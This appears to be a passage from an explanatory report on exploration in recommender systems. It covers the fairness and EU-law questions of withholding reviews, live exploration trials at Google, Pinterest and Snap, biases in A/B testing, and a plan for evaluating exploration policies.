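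Repeat customers can punish a platform that breaks its promises. In the simulations in *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025), users learn from experience to ignore recommendations that don't serve them. But a diner who has one bad meal at a recommended restaurant can't tell whether the platform was honestly experimenting or was paid to promote the restaurant. Competition doesn't solve this problem, because the threat of losing users to a rival also discourages honest exploration.

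An auditor with access to the logs could do better. With a cutoff of 0.7, for example, the platform should never have sent diner 2 to B when A's quality was above 0.7. The auditor would also need to check that the platform measures quality by diners' experience rather than its own earnings.

### Whether withholding reviews is fair

A BIC scheme still denies diner 2 the expected gain of 0.08 from reading diner 1's review. Also, with a cutoff of 0.8, in half of the cases where the platform recommends B, it knows that A has the higher expected value, by 0.2 on average.

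One defence is that people might agree to the scheme before knowing their place in the queue. Average quality is higher under the scheme than under full disclosure with five or more diners, but lower with three or four. The argument is weaker if the same people always arrive early, because they lose out repeatedly. It also can't rely on each diner's consent at the time, since diner 2 would choose to see the review if the platform offered it.

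The BIC guarantee covers only the expected reward. A diner who follows the recommendation to choose B still has a 60% chance of a worthless meal, whereas A would probably have been mediocre. A scale from 0 to 1 may also hide serious harm, because a designer could score both a dull meal and food poisoning as 0.

Safety checks therefore have to come before exploration, and the platform should not withhold any report of danger. It can also limit how often each person explores, and publish the full record once it has learned enough. For restaurant recommendations, these precautions and a clear public description of the policy make a reasonable case for briefly withholding some reviews. The case is much weaker when a bad choice does serious harm or can't be undone.

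### What EU law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options users have to change those parameters. The law firm Freshfields notes that platforms must explain why they suggest certain content and the parameters' relative importance, but don't have to disclose every parameter.

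Article 27 fits the theory fairly well, because it requires platforms to disclose the main parameters but not the results, and a BIC scheme needs users to know the policy but not the past results. A platform that explores with 44% of its users would struggle to argue that exploration is not a main parameter, but the case is less clear at 2.7%. A general statement that some recommendations are experiments might satisfy the law, but users would need more detail to judge whether the recommendations are worth following.

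Very large platforms must also offer a recommender option that doesn't use profiling, assess and reduce systemic risks, give regulators and vetted researchers access to data, and undergo a yearly independent audit. The audit could make a promised policy more credible if it covered the exploration rule.

The European Commission is already applying the risk rules to recommender design. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA. TikTok called the finding "categorically false", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. In November, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk that its feed repeatedly recommends similar harmful videos. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that this also matters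 for other very large platforms with similar feeds. A platform of that size would have to consider how its experiments might affect vulnerable users, even if every recommendation passed the BIC test.

Consumer law is a more likely obstacle to withholding reviews. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading omissions of material information, so presenting selected reviews as the complete record would be risky. On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would ban any trader's online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some infringements.

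The proposal is not yet law, and it is unclear how it would apply to exploration. A platform could argue that it discloses its policy and that nobody should expect to lose by following it. A regulator could reply that the platform withheld the review because diner 2 would have gone elsewhere after seeing it.

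## Measuring exploration in a running recommender system

A platform that adopts an exploration policy still has to test whether it works. Live trials at Google, Pinterest and Snap show how much the result depends on the experiment's design.

### Google's first trials

Exploration can benefit the person who does it. Someone who watches only cooking videos may enjoy one about astronomy and then want more. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, tested this on a Google platform with billions of users. Their baseline system learned from users' reactions and picked hundreds of candidates from 10 million items for a separate system to rank. They made three changes to it:

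- Entropy regularization spreads recommendations more evenly over the catalogue, whether or not users like the result.
- Intrinsic motivation multiplies the system's reward by four when a user enjoys an item from a topic that is new to them, judged by the past seven days.
- An extra marker in the user's history flags these discoveries, which helps the system follow them up.

The researchers measured serendipity by counting the recommendations a user enjoyed on topics new to that user. The first three columns of numbers below come from logged data, and the last comes from live tests.

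| Method | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Topic serendipity | Live effect on enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 | – |
| Entropy regularization (stronger version) | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 | Slightly negative |
| Intrinsic motivation | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 | Significant gain |
| Intrinsic motivation and marker | 0.063 | 0.859 | 0.046 | Further significant gain |

All three methods increased diversity by the same amount, so diversity alone does not explain the gains. In the six-week test of intrinsic motivation, users engaged with more topics each week than the control group, and the difference kept growing. The marker, tested for two weeks, turned more casual users (those active on one to four of the previous 14 days) into regular users. Logged data did not always predict live results. Defining novelty by content provider instead of topic raised provider serendipity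 by 11.5% in the logs but did not change users' enjoyment in the live system.

An ordinary A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or the new system, can detect these gains because the users who explore also receive the benefit. It works less well for trials of new items, because those trials mainly help other users. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) note that regular A/B tests of exploration often show neutral or negative effects on engagement. They therefore measure first whether exploration enlarges the pool of items the recommender can usefully suggest, and then whether a larger pool improves users' long-term experience.

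A platform can test the second step by hiding part of the catalogue from some users. But hiding items at random removes established favourites as well as obscure items, while exploration mostly adds new items. The loss from a smaller pool may therefore overstate the gain from exploration.

A platform can test whether exploration enlarges the pool by dividing both users and items between two policies and counting the discoveries under each. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) used this design to test a filter on a short-video service. The filter withholds a new video from a user whose predicted satisfaction rate is more than two standard deviations below the video's estimated average. If the estimate starts from a uniform prior, the cutoff is about 7% when 3 of the first 10 viewers are satisfied and about 21% when 30 of the first 100 are. The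 filter would therefore withhold the video from a user with a predicted rate of 15% in the second case but not in the first.

The filter reduced exploratory impressions by 20%, yet the pool of recommendable videos grew by 10% and two measures of satisfaction rose by 50% and 40%. Better targeting can therefore find more recommendable videos with fewer exploratory impressions. However, a video's satisfaction rate then applies to the audience the filter selected, not to users in general.

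### Language models and other recent trials

A recommender trained on past choices tends to suggest topics that its users already combine. A language model can propose other topics from its general knowledge. *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2024) describes live tests of this idea on a short-video platform with billions of users. Given two topics from a user's history, the model predicts a new one, and an ordinary recommender then picks videos on that topic.

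Google put this method into production, but had trouble making the suggestions both new and appealing. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training the model directly on user feedback made it keep predicting popular words such as "cat" and "toys". The share of correctly formatted answers also fell from over 99% to 2%. The researchers instead generated five times as many suggestions and used a second model, trained on users' combined feedback, to select the best. This increased completed views and the number of topics users engaged with, but made the suggestions slightly less novel. *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (2025) reports that, in a live test of over 30 days, a model that also examines video frames produced more novel and higher-quality suggestions than existing systems.

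*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent of these trials, which gave a language model a longer viewing history. The model summarized each user's interests and suggested related new ones. Over more than 30 days, watch time rose by 0.04% and the number of active users by 0.03%, both statistically significant. For someone who watches an hour a day, 0.04% is about 1.4 seconds more a day. Most of the improvement in satisfied watch time came from casual users.

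These language-model trials divide users, but not videos, between test and control groups. They therefore measure the benefit to people who receive the suggestions, but leave out much of what the system learns from those people's choices and can use when recommending videos to everyone else.

Pinterest measures that wider benefit with a long-running holdout group, which Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe in *PinEqualizer*. The holdout group sees only content from before the test began. Other users also see new content, but Pinterest randomly removes an equal amount of content for them to keep both groups' catalogues the same size. An item "graduates" if, within a set time, it collects enough positive engagement to make its engagement rate predictable.

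| Measure at Pinterest | Change |
|---|---|
| Impressions of fresh content since 2024 | +350% |
| Positive engagement with under-explored items, by product | +13% to +37% |
| Items graduating within 28 days, 2025 against 2024 | +41% |
| Additional successful sessions due to new content, 2025 against 2024 | +24% in North America, +49% elsewhere |

The 24% growth in the last row applies to the sessions added by new content, not to all sessions. If new content added 3 sessions per 100 in 2024, growth of 24% would raise this to 3.7. The holdout measures the value of all new content, including items that would have succeeded without deliberate exploration. Better uploads in 2025 could also have contributed to the increase.

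Some of Pinterest's gains came without deliberate exploration. On its page of related items, changes to the ranking system's inputs, such as relying less on past engagement, raised engagement with under-explored items by 18.5%, while a bonus for items with few impressions raised it by only 3.1%. Biased predictions were therefore an important reason users saw so little new content, and correcting them doesn't require anyone to accept a recommendation the platform expects to be worse.

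Some trials are too short to measure long-term value. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation* (2026) reports higher watch time and more likes in a five-day test on a platform with hundreds of millions of daily users. Testing on more users makes the estimate of first-week effects more precise, but it doesn't show what happens in the second month.

### Why an ordinary A/B test can miss the benefit

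Suppose a restaurant app sends each of 1,000 diners to restaurant A or restaurant B. A's rate of good meals is 0.6, and B's is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. The old algorithm is greedy, while the new one sends its first 20 diners to B. The app randomly assigns 500 diners to each algorithm. After the first 40 diners, 20 from each group, it retrains both algorithms on the results from both groups.

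Twenty meals are almost always enough to tell whether B is good. Both algorithms then send everyone to the better restaurant, where the expected rate is 0.7. The expected number of good meals is:

- New algorithm: 20 × 0.5 + 480 × 0.7 = 346
- Old algorithm: 20 × 0.6 + 480 × 0.7 = 348

The test makes exploration look slightly harmful, because the control group benefits from the experiment without sharing its losses. But if the app had used the old algorithm for everyone, nobody would have tried B.

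| Comparison | New algorithm | Old algorithm | Difference per diner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/B test with shared data | 346 of 500 | 348 of 500 | −0.004 |
| A/B test with separate data | 346 of 500 | 300 of 500 | +0.092 |
| One algorithm for all 1,000 diners | 696 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | +0.096 |

The last row shows the quantity that matters for the launch decision, which *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls the global treatment effect. Adding more diners would not correct the shared-data result, because the control group's algorithm would still learn from the new algorithm's trials.

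*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls this error symbiosis bias and confirms it with data from a large A/B test on a global recommender. The bias can also favour exploration. If A's quality were uncertain too, the new algorithm could learn about A from the control group while using its own trials on B.

Training each algorithm only on its own group's data removes this route but leaves each with less data, so a large model might do badly in a small test even if it would work well for all users. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping the combined data and weighting each observation by how likely it would be under the algorithm in training. The old restaurant algorithm would never have sent anybody to B, so the 20 meals there would get a weight of zero in its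 training data. The method depends on accurate weights, which are harder to estimate for a system with millions of items.

### Splitting the catalogue as well as the users

Separating the training data doesn't remove all bias from an experiment, because new items also compete for attention. Suppose 100 new videos share 10,000 exploratory impressions, or 100 each. A platform tests a boost on half of them. The boosted videos now get 150 impressions each and the control videos get 50, so the boost appears to triple exposure. But if the platform boosted all 100 videos, each would again get 100 impressions.

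A two-sided experiment avoids this by dividing both users and items. Each group of users sees only items from its own part of the catalogue, so the two groups of items don't compete. Su and colleagues' version, the user-corpus co-diverted experiment, can measure how many items each policy discovers, which an ordinary A/B test can't do because an item that becomes popular through one group's trials is then available to both. If a shared model still learns from both groups, the platform also has to separate the training data.

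Splitting the catalogue also has a drawback, which Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured at Snap in *The Price of Isolation*. Their A/A test gave every group the same policy, so any difference between groups came from the experiment's design. Two groups each contained 10% of viewers. One could see exploratory content from 70% of creators, and the other from only 10%.

In the group with the smaller catalogue, views of exploratory content fell by just 1.2%, but view time fell by 12.3% and completed views by 19.0%. In a smaller group, with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, view time fell by 29.8%. A likely explanation is that a smaller catalogue contains fewer excellent matches for each viewer. If a share p of the catalogue remains, the paper's cautious model puts the loss at

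1 − p^(1/α)

where a higher α means that exceptional matches are rarer. The model fitted to view time has α = 14.9. It predicts a loss of 0.7% when 10% of the catalogue disappears, and a separate experiment measured 1.2%, with a margin of error of 0.7 percentage points. However, it predicted only 21.3% for the smallest group, well below the actual loss.

When both groups in an A/B test have equally small catalogues, most of this loss cancels out of the comparison. But the result still applies to a poorer service than users will get after launch, and a good new item may matter more in the smaller catalogues because it has fewer rivals. To keep the loss of view time below 5%, each group would need 47% of users and creators, so the platform could run only one such test at a time. Two separate groups can't keep the loss of completed views below 5%.

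Pinterest rejected the two-sided design for similar reasons. Gudmundsson and colleagues object that dividing every catalogue across search and recommendations would cost too much, and that a partial catalogue misrepresents users' experience. For most decisions they run ordinary A/B tests and measure positive engagement with under-explored items, and they use the holdout to check long-term value. They expect leakage between groups to make their estimates too low, but consider it small.

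| Design | What it can identify | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Users split, data shared | Immediate effect on users | Control group gains from the trials |
| Users and training data split | Effect including what each algorithm learns | Less data for each algorithm |
| Users and items split | Items discovered under each policy | Smaller catalogues for users |
| Part of the catalogue hidden from some users | Value of a larger catalogue | Doesn't show that exploration enlarges it |
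| New content withheld from some users | Long-term value of new content | Doesn't isolate deliberate exploration |

### Exposure, acceptance and welfare

Exposure, acceptance and welfare are separate measures, and success on one does not imply success on the others. A platform can increase exposure on its own by showing new items more often. Acceptance depends on whether users choose those items, and welfare depends on whether users end up better off than they would have been with another choice.

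Suppose that a platform raises impressions of new videos from 1 million to 4.5 million, and the share that users watch falls from 10% to 3%. Impressions grow by 350%, but views grow by only 35%, from 100,000 to 135,000. Suppose also that each view is worth 0.5 points more to the user than the usual alternative, and that each ignored recommendation wastes attention worth 0.02 points. The immediate effect on welfare then goes from a gain of 32,000 points to a loss of 19,800. Later users might gain enough to make up for this loss, but counting impressions or views would not reveal whether they did.

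Exposure can also be low when acceptance is high. In the persona trial, videos from the suggested new interests got 40.91% fewer impressions than videos from users' known interests, but users were 13.6% more likely to watch them when shown them. Multiplying 0.591 by 1.136 gives 0.67, so the new interests still produced about a third fewer views. Wang, Huang and colleagues conclude that the ranking system has difficulty surfacing novel content. But the ranking system may also have shown only the most promising new videos, in which case users would have been less likely to watch the others. To find out, the platform would have to show a random sample of the rejected videos.

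| Quantity | Logs needed | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Items entering and leaving each stage of selection, and impressions that users actually saw | Survival rates of new and established items |
| Acceptance | The choices on display, their positions, and clicks, skips and viewing time | New and established items in randomly assigned positions |
| Welfare | Completed views, later ratings, complaints, survey answers and return visits | Outcomes with and without the recommendation |

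Recording every stage helps locate where new content is lost, as Pinterest's logs show. For related items, new content reached the ranking system at about the same rate as established content, but mostly ranked too low for users to see. In search, the losses began earlier, when the system retrieved candidates. User surveys would not have revealed either problem, because people can't reject items they never see.

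Welfare is the hardest of the three to measure. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) argues that a recommender should lead users to better items than they would have chosen without it. Measuring this requires data on users' beliefs, since a recommendation adds little if the user would have watched the film anyway. The MovieLens experiment collected such data by asking users what they expected of films and withholding recommendations for a random selection of films.

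An average across users can hide which of them benefit from exploration. In a 20-week experiment on a German news site, Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021) found in *The Editor and the Algorithm* that data from more readers increased clicks only for readers with near-average tastes. The experiment was not about exploration, but it suggests that people with unusual tastes could get worse recommendations during trials without benefiting much from the data from other users' trials. A platform should therefore report later benefits separately for such users.

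### How close live systems come to a BIC scheme

None of the papers on these trials describes a BIC scheme. They mention no announced exploration rule that users could reason about and no estimate of users' prior beliefs, and they don't test whether following a recommendation is in each user's interest. The trials show that platforms can explore and sometimes benefit users, but they don't show that the incentive theory works in practice.

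Recommender systems commonly mix exploratory items into a list of ordinary recommendations without marking them, as Kim (2021) describes in *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems*. This is the closest common practice to hidden exploration in the theory, which also limits the share of exploratory items so that an informed user would still want to follow the recommendations. Without that limit, an informed user might not want to follow them.

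Some platforms limit how bad an exploratory recommendation can be. Pinterest's search gives an exploration bonus only to new items that meet a minimum standard of relevance, and YouTube's filter withholds videos from users who are unlikely to enjoy them. But YouTube's filter compares a user's predicted satisfaction to the video's own average, not to the user's best alternative as the BIC condition requires, so a weak video may pass even though almost everyone would prefer something else.

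A platform could test the incentive condition more directly by randomly replacing a small share of its recommendations of item B with the user's usual favourite and comparing the outcomes. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 recommendations of B are well informed and improve the outcome by 0.1 each, while 100 are experiments and worsen it by 0.3 each. The average gain is 0.06, so users do better on average by following the recommendation. The test has to include both kinds of recommendation because users can't tell them apart. It wouldn't measure what users believe, however, and laboratory participants often refused recommendations that were in their interest.

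### An evaluation plan

1. **Choose the main outcome before starting.** If the aim is to broaden users' interests, measure their later enjoyment. If it is to find good new items, count items that reach a fixed standard of evidence, and check separately whether later users benefit from them.
2. **Measure the cost of isolation.** Run a short A/A test with a smaller catalogue, as Shen and colleagues recommend, and choose the smallest groups that keep the loss acceptable and still provide enough data. If no split works, randomize fairly self-contained clusters of users and items, or switch the whole service between policies over time. Switching suits exploration only if the platform can also reset what the algorithm has learned.
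3. **Run two tests.** Use an ordinary A/B test to detect immediate harm to users, and a two-sided or data-separated test to measure learning. A disappointing result in the first should not by itself end the second.
4. **Keep a long-term comparison group.** Follow it for longer than new items normally need to find an audience. Pinterest's 28-day measure of graduation, for example, would make a five-day test far too short.
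5. **Record exposure, acceptance and welfare separately.** Include users who leave, since an average over those who remain can rise simply because dissatisfied people have gone.

The stopping rules should also be in place before the first trial:

- **For an item:** Stop exploring once it has proved itself or is very unlikely to do so. If the standard is a success rate of 0.6, an item that succeeds in 40% of trials falls clearly short after about 24 trials, when a rough 95% interval no longer reaches 0.6. Pinterest uses a similar rule to retire items from exploration.
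- **For a user:** Stop adding unfamiliar items when more of them no longer improve the user's experience. To find this point, *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* recommends looking at the effect of each further increase, as well as at differences between users.
- **For safety:** Withdraw an item immediately after a credible report of serious harm, without waiting for statistical significance.
- **For the experiment:** Fix its length, or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks. Five ordinary checks at the 5% level raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14%. Early losses are normal, so end the test early only if they exceed a limit set in advance.
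- **For the policy:** Reduce exploration when its cost exceeds the gain to later users. If 1,000 explorers lose 0.1 points each and 50,000 later users gain 0.001 each, the policy costs 100 points and returns only 50.
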